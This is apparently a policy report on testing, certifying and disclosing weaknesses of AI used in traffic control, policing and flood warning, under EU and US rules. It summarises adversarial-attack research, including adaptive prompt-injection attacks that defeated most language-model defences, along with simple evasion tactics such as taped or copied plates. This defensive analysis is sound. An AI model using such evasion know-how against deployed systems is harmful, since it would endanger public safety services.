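ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, adopted EN 304 223 in the winter of 2025–26, building on a code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. The standard calls for developers to test security before release and for operators to test again before deployment, preferably with independent testers. It also calls for developers to treat a major update as a new version that needs new tests. Agencies can follow it today, but it is voluntary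 and gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### What American agencies must test

In the United States, the agency using the system is responsible for this assurance. Before deploying high-impact AI, a federal agency must test it in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes" and write an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review. A named official then signs to accept the risk. If the agency lacks access to the vendor's code, model or data, it must test the system by querying it and observing the outputs, or by giving the vendor test data and getting results back.

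The Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to monitor deployed AI systems for harm to their performance and security, and for changes in the systems, their data or their surroundings. It never mentions testing a system by attacking it. An agency could satisfy the testing rule by running a traffic controller for a month of ordinary traffic in which nobody tried to deceive it. The usual federal security authorisation still applies, but it deals mainly with networks and accounts.

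*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares these rules with the Biden administration's. The earlier memorandum assigned independent evaluation to the agency's chief AI officer or an advisory board, while the current rules let any uninvolved colleague do it. They also let the agency decide how often and how thoroughly to reassess a system.

| Document | Status | Whom it binds | Attack testing |
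|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15, EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties still to start | Providers of high-risk systems | Requires measures against attacks but names no test |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | Nobody | Has clauses on adversarial and red-team testing |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published, voluntary | Nobody, unless a contract adopts it | Asks for security tests before release and deployment |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | In force | US federal agencies | Requires testing and monitoring, but names no attack test |

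### "It passed the test, so it is secure"

Officials and vendors often treat a passed test as proof of security. The inference needs four premises:

1. The test covered what attackers can do.
2. Attackers do not adapt to the defence.
3. The deployed system is the one that the tester examined.
4. Its surroundings stay the same.

Any of them can fail while the test result itself remains perfectly accurate.

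Testers need to work out what attackers can do before they can test for it, but they tend to use whatever attacks they have to hand. The morph detectors in NIST's guidance did far better on forgeries made with familiar software, so the choice of test photographs could make a detector look good or bad. The remedy is to write the threat model first, then test as many of the feasible attacks as the budget allows, starting with the crudest, which did as much damage at the Cologne junction as the informed ones.

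The number of attempts also matters. If a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence (3 divided by 300). At a 1% success rate, somebody who tries once a day still has a $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ chance of succeeding at least once in 100 days. The 1% bound also applies only to attacks like those the tester tried, and a real attacker will look for a different kind.

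Attackers adapt once they learn that there is a defence to get around. A tester who tried only sudden jumps against a limit on queue growth would truthfully report 100% detection, and an attacker who added cars gradually would still get through every time. In an adaptive test, the tester knows how the defence works and attacks the model and the defence together. With $h$ as the detector's suspicion score and $\tau$ as the level that raises an alarm, the tester looks for a change $d$ such that

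$$f(x+d) \in G, \qquad h(x+d) \le \tau, \qquad d \in C.$$

The added condition reduces the number of attacks that work. If a serious search finds none that still do, that is some evidence that the defence is effective.

A search for successful attacks can mislead, because a defence may break the tester's tools without making the model harder to fool. If a defence rounds off its inputs, for example, the model's gradient no longer shows how to change an input to fool the model, so an attack that follows the gradient fails. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found such effects in seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference. They then broke six of the nine completely and one partly. Two simple checks can help reveal the problem. An attack with no limit on the size of its changes should succeed every time,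 and one that follows the gradient should normally beat random noise. If either check fails, the tester's method is probably flawed.

The pattern has repeated with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. A city planning to use a vision-language model with its road cameras should ask whether the vendor's figure comes from tests with adaptive attacks.

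The deployed system often differs from the tested one because the vendor updates the model, an officer lowers the alert threshold, or a contractor replaces the camera or connects a new data source. Flock raised this objection to findings from a second-hand Flock camera, and a favourable result from an atypical device would deserve the same doubt.

Under change control, the tester records exactly what was tested, including version numbers, thresholds, connected sensors and a checksum of the model file, and the agency decides in advance which changes will require a new test. The AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. But for systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. A provider could therefore declare its retraining in advance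 and avoid a new assessment, even though retraining can introduce poisoned data.

A test result can go out of date even if the software doesn't change, because the site changes or because someone publishes a free tool that does what once required a specialist. Agencies can repeat tests on a fixed schedule and after events such as the publication of a new attack, and they can run trials in the field. The National Physical Laboratory's study of live face recognition is a useful model, though a trial of manipulation would ask some volunteers to try to avoid recognition.

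An agency can run a trial attack without jamming a real junction by leaving the old controller in charge of the lights. The new controller receives the same live data plus invented cars, and the agency logs what it would have done. This shows how often a false report changes the new controller's decision, but not how queues would have built up afterwards, so the agency still needs a simulation for that.

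A good test report supports a modest claim that a given version of a system, at a given site, withstood a particular group of attackers for a stated number of days of effort. The number of days belongs in the claim because surviving an afternoon of attacks is very little evidence that a system resists manipulation.

### Attack tests and mathematical certificates

An attack test can prove that a system is vulnerable but not that it is secure, because the tester may have missed an attack. Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a given set $C$ can alter the system's output. The value of the proof depends on whether $C$ contains the changes that real attackers make.

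The best-known method for large neural networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Suppose the top answer has probability at least $p_A$ under the noise, and the runner-up at most $p_B$. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value in the image, with values running from 0 to 1. The top answer then cannot change as long as that size stays below

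$$R = \frac{s}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $s$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

The formula follows from a limit on how far an attacker can shift the vote. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image, and an attacker who changes the image by a distance $D$ moves the cloud by $D$. In the worst case, the top answer's probability falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - D/s)$ while the runner-up's rises to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + D/s)$. These are equal when $D = R$, so the top answer always wins below that distance. More noise widens the cloud and increases the radius for a given vote, but it also makes the images harder to classify, which lowers $p_A$.

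With $s = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the two conversions give 2.33 and −2.33, and $R \approx 0.58$. Now put a sticker on the object. If it covers 50 by 50 pixels in the picture and changes each of the three colour values by 0.5, it alters 7,500 values, and the size of the change is

$$\sqrt{7{,}500 \times 0.5^2} \approx 43.$$

That is about 74 times the certified radius, so the certificate says nothing about the sticker. The sticker might fail or succeed.

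The radius covers only very small changes to a photograph. It allows a change of 0.5 to one colour value of one pixel, but not to two of them, which would be a combined distance of 0.71. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image, it allows each value to change by about 0.0015, less than half a step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Raising the radius to 43 at the same probabilities would take a noise level of almost 19 on values that run from 0 to 1, which would obliterate the image.

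Certificates are also limited in practice because each one holds for a single image. A developer can report what share of the test images had a radius above 0.5, but the system would have to compute a new radius for the image of each passing car. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to compute its radius. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their system gave a correct answer with a certified radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of the images.

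Other certificates are designed for stickers. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) covers different parts of the image with masks, so that at least one mask hides a patch of a given size wherever it is, and compares the model's answers on the masked images. On ImageNet it guaranteed a correct answer for 62.1% of images against one square patch covering 2% of the picture, placed anywhere. That is a much more realistic threat for a roadside camera. The guarantee still holds only for a single patch of limited size, and classifying a whole photograph is easier than finding every car in a busy street.

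For a system with few possible inputs, an engineer may be able to test every input instead of constructing a proof. The Cologne attacker could add between zero and ten cars to each of two lanes, which makes 121 possible reports, including the true one. A controller that decides every 10 seconds makes 360 decisions an hour, so testing every report at every decision would take 43,560 runs. An ordinary computer could probably finish these in minutes, and the engineer would learn exactly which false reports change which decisions. The test would not capture how one bad decision affects later queues. Some useful guarantees don't depend on the model. If a separate timer ends any red light after 90 seconds, an engineer can verify that limit by inspecting only the timer.

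An agency will usually need both kinds of evidence. A certificate is valid only while the model and the definition of $C$ stay the same, and most realistic definitions have no certificate yet. For plate readers, gunshot detectors and flood models, attack testing will probably remain the main evidence for some time.

### Who does the checking

The AI Act leaves most of the checking to the provider. For high-risk systems used in road traffic, emergency calls and most police work, the provider assesses its own product and signs a declaration of conformity, with no outside examination.

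Face recognition and other biometric identification are the exception. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. Most of the standards are still missing, so outside assessment is compulsory for now. If the customer is a police force, a market surveillance authority, typically the data protection regulator, acts as the notified body. The assessor gets the documentation and, where necessary, the data and the model, and must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It is unclear whether data protection regulators have staff who know how to attack a face recognition system.

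| Checker | What they can examine | What a buyer learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Everything | A declaration, plus the tested levels of robustness and cybersecurity in the instructions for use | It picks the attacks and wants to sell the product |
| Notified body, or authority in that role | Documents, data and, if necessary, the model | A certificate with conclusions and conditions, valid for up to four years | Rarely involved outside biometrics and regulated products |
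| Agency | Its own installation, often only inputs and outputs | How the system behaves with its own sensors and staff | Few agencies can design a good attack |
| Independent tester | Whatever the client allows | Specific weaknesses, if the buyer sees the full report | The client sets the scope and may release only a summary |

The provider's detailed test reports go into technical documentation, which the Act makes available to regulators but not to buyers. Agencies can more easily see the instructions for use, which must state the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested, but they can learn little from a single figure with no threat model. An agency that wants the test reports needs a contract that entitles it to them.

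Independent testing also has limits. NIST's face recognition evaluations are rigorous and public, but NIST tests the software that developers submit, which may differ from the version they sell. Bishop Fox examined Flock's products for Flock, and the public got only a summary. Buyers should check any such report for the version tested, what the testers knew, how long they spent and which attacks worked. If no attack worked, the system may be well protected or the test may have been too narrow.

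Only the agency's own test includes its junctions, cameras and dispatchers. The test can be quite simple. A technician can tape over part of the plate on a council van and drive past a plate reader, or park a car on a detector loop and watch how the signals respond. These tests don't show whether a system would resist a skilled attacker, but most people with a motive to fool these systems lack that skill.

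### How federal agencies met the April 2026 deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the 3 April 2026 deadline for the minimum practices (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

The Department of Veterans Affairs had the fullest record. It filled in nine compliance fields for each of 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four others back to the pre-deployment stage or retired them. The Labor Department reported full compliance for its only such use. NASA also claimed compliance for its single use, though its inventory showed that neither monitoring nor the independent review was complete. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements.

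Some duties no longer applied because agencies reclassified their systems. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system as not high-impact, and the Energy Department did the same for two Microsoft Copilot tools. These decisions may well be right, since an office assistant poses less risk than a traffic signal, but they also show that an agency can comply by reclassifying a system without changing it. Formal waivers were rare. The Energy Department reported one, which excused a document search tool at Los Alamos from independent review.

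The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had neither responded to FedScoop nor posted updated inventories. They run much of the federal AI that matters for traffic, policing and flood warning, which falls to Commerce's National Weather Service. Under its own policy, the Transportation Department bases the degree of oversight on the "frequency, persistence, and impact of use", not on how easily somebody could fool the system.

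Homeland Security's AI inventory, updated in July, lists more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved its license plate tool, operational since September 2025, back to "pilot" without giving a reason. That status can exempt a tool from the minimum practices. ICE also deleted the entry's safeguard fields, which had all read "in-progress". Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers and erased safeguard information it had already entered. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, conclude that the department and ICE fell short of even minimal transparency standards.

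The Justice Department had still not posted an update by August. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the FBI had completed none of the requirements for the nine deployed high-impact uses it disclosed in January. Before the deadline, MeriTalk reported that other parts of the department were in a similar position, with all the work under way. The FBI now has 139 approved uses, up from 50 in the January inventory, and its chief AI officer says some will count as high-impact. She also says a review board tests each use in various environments, so the FBI may be doing more than its paperwork shows.

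Agencies were also slow to comply with earlier federal AI rules. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify that agencies had carried out fewer than 40% of the actions those rules required. Inventories are also a weak measure of security. An entry marked "complete" for testing shows only that an agency tested the system for something. Because the memorandum doesn't require attack tests, nobody may have tried to fool the system.

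## Transparency, and whether disclosure helps attackers

An agency that tries to fool its own system ends up with a list of ways to do it, and must decide who may read that list. Operators need to know where the system is weak, and regulators need to judge whether the vendor tested it properly. Residents have a fair claim to know what the system does and how often it goes wrong, but manipulators can read anything that residents can.

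### What the vendor must tell the agency

In the EU, the provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, a page of its online edition of the amended AI Act, these must cover any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that could affect the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. For an agency worried about manipulation, this information may be more useful than the test result. A vendor that knows its signal controller accepts unchecked radio reports, or that its camera logs nothing when tape covers a plate, would have to tell the buyer. Because cybersecurity concerns deliberate attacks, it would be hard for the vendor to argue that "circumstances" covers only conditions such as fog and darkness.

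The instructions must also list any changes the provider planned at the first assessment. Because planned retraining does not trigger a new assessment, this list may be the agency's only warning that the model will learn from new data.

American agencies have less guidance. In memorandum M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget encourages them, "where practicable", to document the known limits of the AI they buy and the origin of its training data.

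In return, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires European agencies to follow the system's instructions, monitor it and assign competent people to oversee it. A public authority must not use a high-risk system that it finds missing from the EU's database. Read literally, that would ban every road traffic system on the high-risk list, because the European Commission's *Article 49* requires those to be registered nationally instead. Legislators can hardly have intended this, and a regulator would presumably accept the national entry.

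### What oversight bodies can see

Regulators can read the technical documentation, including the test reports that buyers do not automatically get. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can also obtain documents when they need them for their work. Under the European Union's July amendment, they request them from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the provider or the agency if necessary. These bodies keep any power they already had to request documents directly from the company.

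Police forces that use face matching on recorded images must document each use in the case file and report every year to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. The reports can leave out sensitive operational data and combine several deployments. A force could well treat details of a disguise that defeats its software as sensitive operational data, so regulators may not learn about evasion from the annual reports.

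Article 27 also requires a public body to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. The body has to work out whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, how staff will oversee it and what will happen if the harm occurs, then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Road traffic systems and other critical infrastructure on the high-risk list are exempt, and the July amendment did not change that. Even without the exemption, an assessment might not cover manipulation, because the Act does not require the agency to consider attackers.

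### What the public can look up in Europe

According to the European Commission's *Article 71*, the Commission runs the EU database, and most of it will be open to the public. The information residents can find depends on the type of system.

| System | Where it is registered | Open to the public? | Rights assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk signal controller | National register | The Act does not specify | Exempt |
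| Police face matching | Restricted part of the EU database | No | Required, but no summary in the database |
| Emergency-call triage run by a public body | EU database | Yes | Required, with a summary in the database |
| Traffic tool on the high-risk list that its provider has exempted | EU database | Yes | Not required |

The last row leads to an odd result. If a provider decides that its traffic tool only does preparatory work and is therefore not high-risk, anyone can look up the tool in the EU database, but a more dangerous tool from the same provider goes into a national register that may be closed to the public.

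Only the Commission and certain national authorities can read the restricted police entries. Unlike the public entries, these omit the description of the system's inputs and operating logic, its certificate and its instructions for use, so a regulator who wants them has to ask for them.

For emergency-call triage, by contrast, the provider must put its instructions for use in the public part of the database, and those instructions must describe known circumstances that affect cybersecurity. A hoax caller could therefore read about weaknesses described for the call centre's benefit. Secrecy under the Act depends on the sector, and there is no separate provision for the sensitive parts of a document.

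The July amendment also shortened the entries for exempted systems. Providers no longer have to summarize their reasons for the exemption, although regulators can still request the full assessment. Article 49 still requires police suppliers to fill in one of the deleted fields, which looks like an oversight.

None of this is available yet. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (2026) quotes a press report that the database will not open until the second half of 2027. The amendment postponed the main high-risk duties but not Article 49, so the duty to register has arguably applied since August 2026, even though the database is not open. A provider could argue that it has nothing to register until December 2027, when the rules deciding which systems are high-risk begin to apply. Systems that public authorities already use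 may not appear in the database until August 2030.

### American inventories and waivers

Every US federal agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must list its AI uses at least once a year and publish a version of the list. As far as other law and policy allow, it must also publish a summary of each waiver, with the justification, and of each decision that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact. An agency with no waivers and no such decisions must say so publicly.

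Agencies have to disclose less about pilots. The chief AI officer must certify each one and the agency must track it centrally, but the memorandum does not require anyone to publish the certification. The July change to the immigration agency's plate reader entry therefore matters more, because relabelling the tool a "pilot" could reduce both the safeguards it must have and what the public can learn about them.

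The Biden administration's memorandum required agencies to give the public notice in plain language. Langevin notes that the current memorandum only encourages them to seek feedback. She also lists existing waivers at Homeland Security and at the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, as "undisclosed". Her comparison dates from March 2026, a month before the minimum practices became compulsory, so the two agencies may have had little to disclose.

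A waiver notice could in principle help an attacker, because it identifies a check that the agency skipped. But the agency can say that it skipped an independent review, and why, without describing any weakness the review might have found.

### The British standard

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has two tiers. The first is a short, plain-language description for the general public. The second is longer and meant for specialists. It names the tool's owner and supplier, explains how the tool fits into a decision, describes the model and data, and lists risks and mitigations. A department could choose to include manipulation among those risks. It can also withhold information on grounds similar to those in freedom of information law, such as national security.

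Central departments must use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and so must attached public bodies that serve or regularly deal with the public, which probably include the Environment Agency. Compliance started slowly. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025. Hampshire and Thames Valley police voluntarily published an early record for a tool that estimates the risk of further domestic abuse.

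### Three published entries

Existing entries suggest how much an attacker could learn from a register. In an earlier Justice Department inventory, the FBI described software that scores tips from the public so that staff read the most urgent ones first. The entry's few sentences covered the purpose of the score and the human review that follows, but not how often the score is wrong or what happens when somebody words a tip to get a high score. A hoaxer reading the entry would learn that tips are scored, but not which words raise the score.

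The Commerce Department's inventory listed a machine learning product that gives National Weather Service forecasters a first guess at where excessive rain will fall four to seven days ahead. Its summary said the model was trained on past outlooks and atmospheric data, but did not mention checks on the incoming observations or how forecasters would notice tampering. The summary would not help an attacker plan the kind of calculated attack that Imgrund and colleagues simulated, because that requires knowledge of the model's internals.

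The most informative of the three comes from Amsterdam, which opened a public algorithm register in 2020. The city uses camera cars to check for unpaid parking and described the process step by step. Software reads each plate and looks it up in the national parking register. If it finds no payment or permit, a human inspector examines the pictures, and sometimes the street, for an innocent explanation such as unloading. A driver who gets a ticket can see from this description at which step a person should have reviewed the case.

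A dishonest driver can also work out from the register entry that a plate copied from a car with a permit would pass the second step, so no inspector would see it. He hardly needs the register for that, because drivers already know that paid-up cars don't get tickets. A councillor reading the same entry might ask why no step checks for copied plates.

### The argument for secrecy

Officials who prefer not to publish usually reason that attackers need details, that publication would supply them, and that secrecy keeps attackers from getting them. Each of these claims is true of only some details.

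Many attackers need to know very little about the system they attack. At the simulated Cologne junction, an attacker who always reported the longest possible queue did as much damage as one who could read the controller's internals within the same limits. The officials in Xi'an needed only cotton and access to an air inlet. Hiding the model would have protected neither system. But once an agency checks incoming reports, it has reason to keep the settings of that check secret.

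There is also field evidence that a published detail can help attackers. The Environmental Protection Agency published the calendar in advance for air monitors that ran one day in six, and the air was dirtier on the days they were off. Polluters might have worked out the six-day cycle themselves, but with the calendar they didn't need to.

Alarm thresholds are another detail worth hiding, and the benefit can be estimated. Take the air station that the agency flags when its reading differs from its neighbours' by more than 20 micrograms. Ignoring ordinary variation, an official who knows that number can take almost 20 off the reading every day. Suppose instead that he knows only that the limit lies somewhere between 10 and 30, with every value equally likely. If he lowers the reading by $x$, his chance of staying under the limit is $(30-x)/20$, so the reduction he can expect to get away with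 is

$$x \cdot \frac{30-x}{20}.$$

This is largest at $x = 15$, where it equals 11.25. Secrecy cuts his expected gain by over 40% and leaves him with a one-in-four chance of a visit from a technician.

That protection lasts until somebody tells him the number, and the people most likely to falsify environmental readings often work alongside those who know it. But after a leak, the agency can change a threshold in minutes, while it can't easily move every camera or replace its signal controllers. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, drew the same distinction in 1883, when he argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captures everything except the key. For a public sensor network, the nearest equivalents to a key are thresholds, inspection dates, passwords and the choice of which readings to double-check. An agency should keep these secret, change them regularly,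 and assume that attackers will learn the rest.

It is hard to decide whether camera positions should be published. Cameras stand in plain view, and campaigners and researchers have already mapped many thousands of them, so withholding a list mainly inconveniences people who want to debate their use. A complete map does, however, help drivers avoid them. The Metropolitan Police gives notice of its live face recognition operations and puts up signs, yet it made 962 arrests through them in the year to September 2025. This is some evidence that the tool works even when people can find out about it, though the figure excludes wanted people who saw the notice and stayed away.

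Secrecy also hurts defenders. When a vendor keeps a weakness quiet, the other agencies that bought the same product don't know to compensate for it. An attacker with a strong motive can test the system himself, buy a second-hand device or, as stegan0gram did with a Flock camera, pull one off a pole.

### What to publish and what to keep for auditors

The Office of Management and Budget has a useful test for software that agencies develop or commission. They should release AI code publicly where practicable, unless doing so would create an "identifiable risk", for instance to the security or integrity of their systems. An official who applied this test to registers would have to name the harm that each withheld detail could cause. The test would probably produce something like this:

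| Subject | Safe to publish | For auditors and regulators only |
|---|---|---|
| System | Purpose, vendor, and what its output can trigger | Software versions, network layout |
| Sensors | Types, number and general area | Blind spots, and positions not visible from the street |
| Testing | Who tested it, the kinds of attack tried, the days spent and the share that succeeded | The attacks themselves |
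| Errors | False alarm and miss rates in ordinary use | The exact conditions in which misses cluster |
| Input checks | That they exist, and who reviews flagged readings | Thresholds and inspection dates |
| Incidents | What happened, who was harmed and what changed | The method, until every affected agency has a fix |

Vendors will resist the testing row most, because if a vendor publishes the kinds of attack it tried, a careful reader can see which ones it left out. But an attacker learns little from a broad category such as "covered or altered plates", and without such categories no outsider can tell a serious test from a weak one.

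Error rates need more care, because a detailed breakdown can help people evade the software. A wanted person who sees only the overall miss rate learns that he has some chance of getting past, which he probably assumed already. If he sees that the software misses most people who look down at a certain angle, he learns how to avoid detection. Agencies can publish the overall rate and give the breakdown to auditors, who need it.

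Agencies should usually publish raw environmental readings too, so that outsiders can check them against neighbouring stations. Where people bet on the readings, however, a live feed also shows a tamperer immediately whether the tampering worked. A short delay would remove some of that advantage, but a flood gauge that residents use to decide when to leave should stay live.

Auditors can protect the public only if somebody learns what they found. An agency can report the number of serious findings and how many remain open without describing any of them. Those figures would have been more informative than the public summary of Bishop Fox's work on Flock's products.

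### Reporting a flaw before publishing it

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the details of an unpatched flaw, but only temporarily. Security researchers handle such flaws through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds the flaw reports it privately to the vendor or agency, which confirms it and works on a fix. They agree on a date after which one or both will publish enough for other users to protect themselves. Many researchers allow about 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which mediates between finders and vendors, normally allows 45. Without a deadline, a vendor would have little reason to hurry.

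Since 2020 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has required federal civilian agencies to publish a policy that explains how to report a security flaw and promises not to take legal action against people who act in good faith. The order does not cover cities or state police forces. Each EU country must appoint a team to coordinate disclosures, and from December 2027 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most connected products to have a disclosure policy.

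The promise not to sue researchers matters as much as the deadline. Joshua Michael reported a flaw to Flock and received a letter from its lawyers ten months later. Whether or not the company's complaint has merit, the letter may lead other researchers to publish anonymously or not report flaws at all.

This routine suits a built-in password better than a weakness in a trained model. A vendor can replace a password within weeks, but retraining may only reduce a plate reader's tendency to misread certain patterns. The same pattern may also fool competing products, so a report to one vendor could leave the others exposed. A researcher who finds this kind of weakness probably needs a coordinator who can reach all the vendors and the agencies that use their products. The agencies can then add an interim safeguard, such as a second sensor or an officer's check of every photograph, before any details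 are published. Once the safeguards are in place, the researcher can publish the type of attack and its success rate, and withhold the pattern itself for longer.

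## Resilience when manipulation succeeds

Some weaknesses in trained models have no complete fix, and an agency may learn of others only after somebody has exploited them, so it has to plan for attacks that succeed. Robustness is a system's ability to give the right output despite an attack. Resilience is the ability to limit the harm from a wrong output, keep a basic service running and recover. A plate reader that correctly reads a partly taped plate is robust. A police force is resilient to a false hotlist entry, even with poor software, if its officers phone the agency that listed a car before they stop it.

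Confidence in a robust system can weaken resilience. A city that trusts its new signal controller may stop repairing the loop detectors in the road, and then it has nothing to switch to if someone manipulates the controller.

### Detect, contain, fall back, recover, learn

The same five steps apply to all three services, though the work differs.

| Step | Signal network | Police alert | Flood warning |
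|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Compare reported queues with loops or radar | Compare the photograph with the car, and check that the listing still stands | Compare the gauge with its neighbours and the rainfall |
| Contain | Ignore radio reports from the suspect approach | Hold the response, and warn every agency that received the entry | Take the suspect gauge out of the model but keep recording it |
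| Fall back | Time the lights from the agency's own detectors | Treat the alert as an unconfirmed tip | Use the other gauges, a physics model and an observer at the river |
| Recover | Restore known software and settings, one junction at a time | Correct every copy of the record, and tell anyone police wrongly stopped | Recalibrate the gauge and rerun the forecast |
| Learn | Replay the attack against the repaired system | Count forged alerts separately from ordinary errors | Keep the false readings out of the training data |

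Manipulation is harder to contain in larger systems. Georgia's transport department expects automation to help it coordinate responses statewide instead of device by device, and one of its officials told gHale that systems with such wide reach must be kept from people who want to cause mass disruption. A local override at each junction would let staff disconnect a compromised control centre while keeping the traffic lights working.

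To recover from poisoned training data, an agency needs dated copies of the data and the model from before the attack began, because restoring last week's model may restore the corruption too. The agency also needs to work out when the attack began so that it can choose the right copies.

The safe default differs between services. An officer with a doubtful alert should usually do less, while a forecaster with a doubtful gauge should lean towards issuing a warning. Suppose a needless warning does a town 1 unit of harm, and an unannounced flood does 20 units of harm that a warning would have prevented. The forecaster should then warn whenever the chance of a flood exceeds about 5%. If a gauge reads low but she thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody has tampered with it and the river is about to flood, she should warn. Attackers can exploit either default, by making a gauge read high or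 by wearing down officers' trust in alarms.

### When the fallback is worse than the attack

At the simulated Cologne junction, Saleh and colleagues measured mean waits of 5.3 seconds with honest reports, 27.2 seconds under the heavier attack and 38.9 seconds under fixed timing. If fixed timing is the only fallback, an attacker does more harm by setting off the alarm, which adds 33.6 seconds to the mean wait, than by fooling the controller, which adds 21.9. Setting off the alarm is also easier, since a clumsy false report is enough.

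A fallback that times the lights from the agency's own loops should do better. Assume that it gives a mean wait of 10 seconds, that attacks take up 1% of the time, and that the detector catches 90% of them. The 10 seconds is a guess, and an agency would have to measure its own figure. Let $W_0$ be the wait with honest reports, $W_a$ the wait under attack and $W_f$ the wait on the fallback. Let $p$ be the share of time under attack, $q$ the share of attacks caught, and $f$ the share of honest time that the junction spends on the fallback because of false alarms. Switching reduces the average wait if

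$$p\,q\,(W_a - W_f) > (1-p)\,f\,(W_f - W_0).$$

The left side is the delay saved during attacks, and the right side is the delay that false alarms add on ordinary days. With these numbers,

$$0.01 \times 0.9 \times 17.2 > 0.99 \times f \times 4.7, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f < 3.3\%.$$

When fixed timing is the fallback, $W_a - W_f$ is negative, so switching to it increases the average wait even if the detector never raises a false alarm.

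The I-SIG detector by Shen and colleagues gives some indication of whether a false-alarm rate of 3.3% is achievable, although it protected a different controller. Its more sensitive setting caught 95% of attacks with 7% false alarms. Under the assumptions above, the false-alarm limit for that setting is 3.5%, so it would cause more delay than it prevents. The less sensitive setting caught at least 70% with 1% false alarms, which is below its limit of 2.6%, so it would be worth using.

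That comparison assumes each false alarm affects only one decision. A real junction would probably stay on the fallback for a while to avoid flipping back and forth. If every alarm holds it there for ten minutes, keeping $f$ under 3.3% allows one false alarm in about five hours, or roughly 1,700 decisions. The longer hold also helps during an attack, because one detection protects the junction for the next ten minutes.

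The rarer attacks are, the lower the false alarm rate must be. If attacks take up 0.1% of the time, the rate has to stay under about 0.33%. Since few agencies know how often their signals are attacked, improving the fallback is probably a better investment than tuning the detector. If the fallback gives a 10-second wait, an attacker who can trigger the alarm at will adds only 4.7 seconds.

Delay is only one kind of harm, and its severity depends on who is delayed. Holding up an ambulance on a side road is worse than spreading the same number of seconds over a hundred drivers. False reports can't influence a fixed plan, so an agency that suspects an intruder inside its controller could reasonably switch to one and accept a 38.9-second wait for a few hours. It could shorten that wait by preparing a fixed plan in advance and keeping it suited to current traffic.

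### Services that have run without their usual software

Several American governments have had to run a service without its usual software. The cases below involved older systems, not AI, and all but the first involved an attacker.

In November 2009 the central computer that changed the timing plans of about 750 signals in Montgomery County, Maryland, broke down. The lights kept working, as the fallback's designers intended, but did not switch to their rush-hour plans, and commuters sat in heavy traffic for about two days.

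In August 2006, during a labour dispute, two Los Angeles city traffic engineers got into the signal system and tampered with the lights at four busy junctions. The city took four days to fully restore the system.

Baltimore's emergency call centre lost its automated dispatch software to a ransomware attack in March 2018. For about 17 hours, call takers passed details to dispatchers by phone instead of by computer. The city said emergency services kept responding throughout. Staff could make the switch because they still knew how to work by hand. Staff at a centre that has used automated triage for years may have lost that skill.

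Dallas shows what can happen when a warning system has no partial shutdown. Late on 7 April 2017, somebody used a false radio signal to set off all 156 of the city's storm sirens. They sounded repeatedly for about an hour and a half, until staff turned the whole system off. Residents made about 4,400 emergency calls in three and a half hours, and some callers waited up to six minutes for an answer. The city could not have used the sirens for a real storm until it restored them that weekend, with encryption added.

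These outages lasted from hours to days, far longer than the ten-minute hold in the calculation. After a break-in, staff have to find out what the intruder changed before they can trust the system again, so people may have to rely on the fallback for most of a week.

### What a human overseer can notice

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, override its output, stop it in a safe state and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police where they consider the rule disproportionate.

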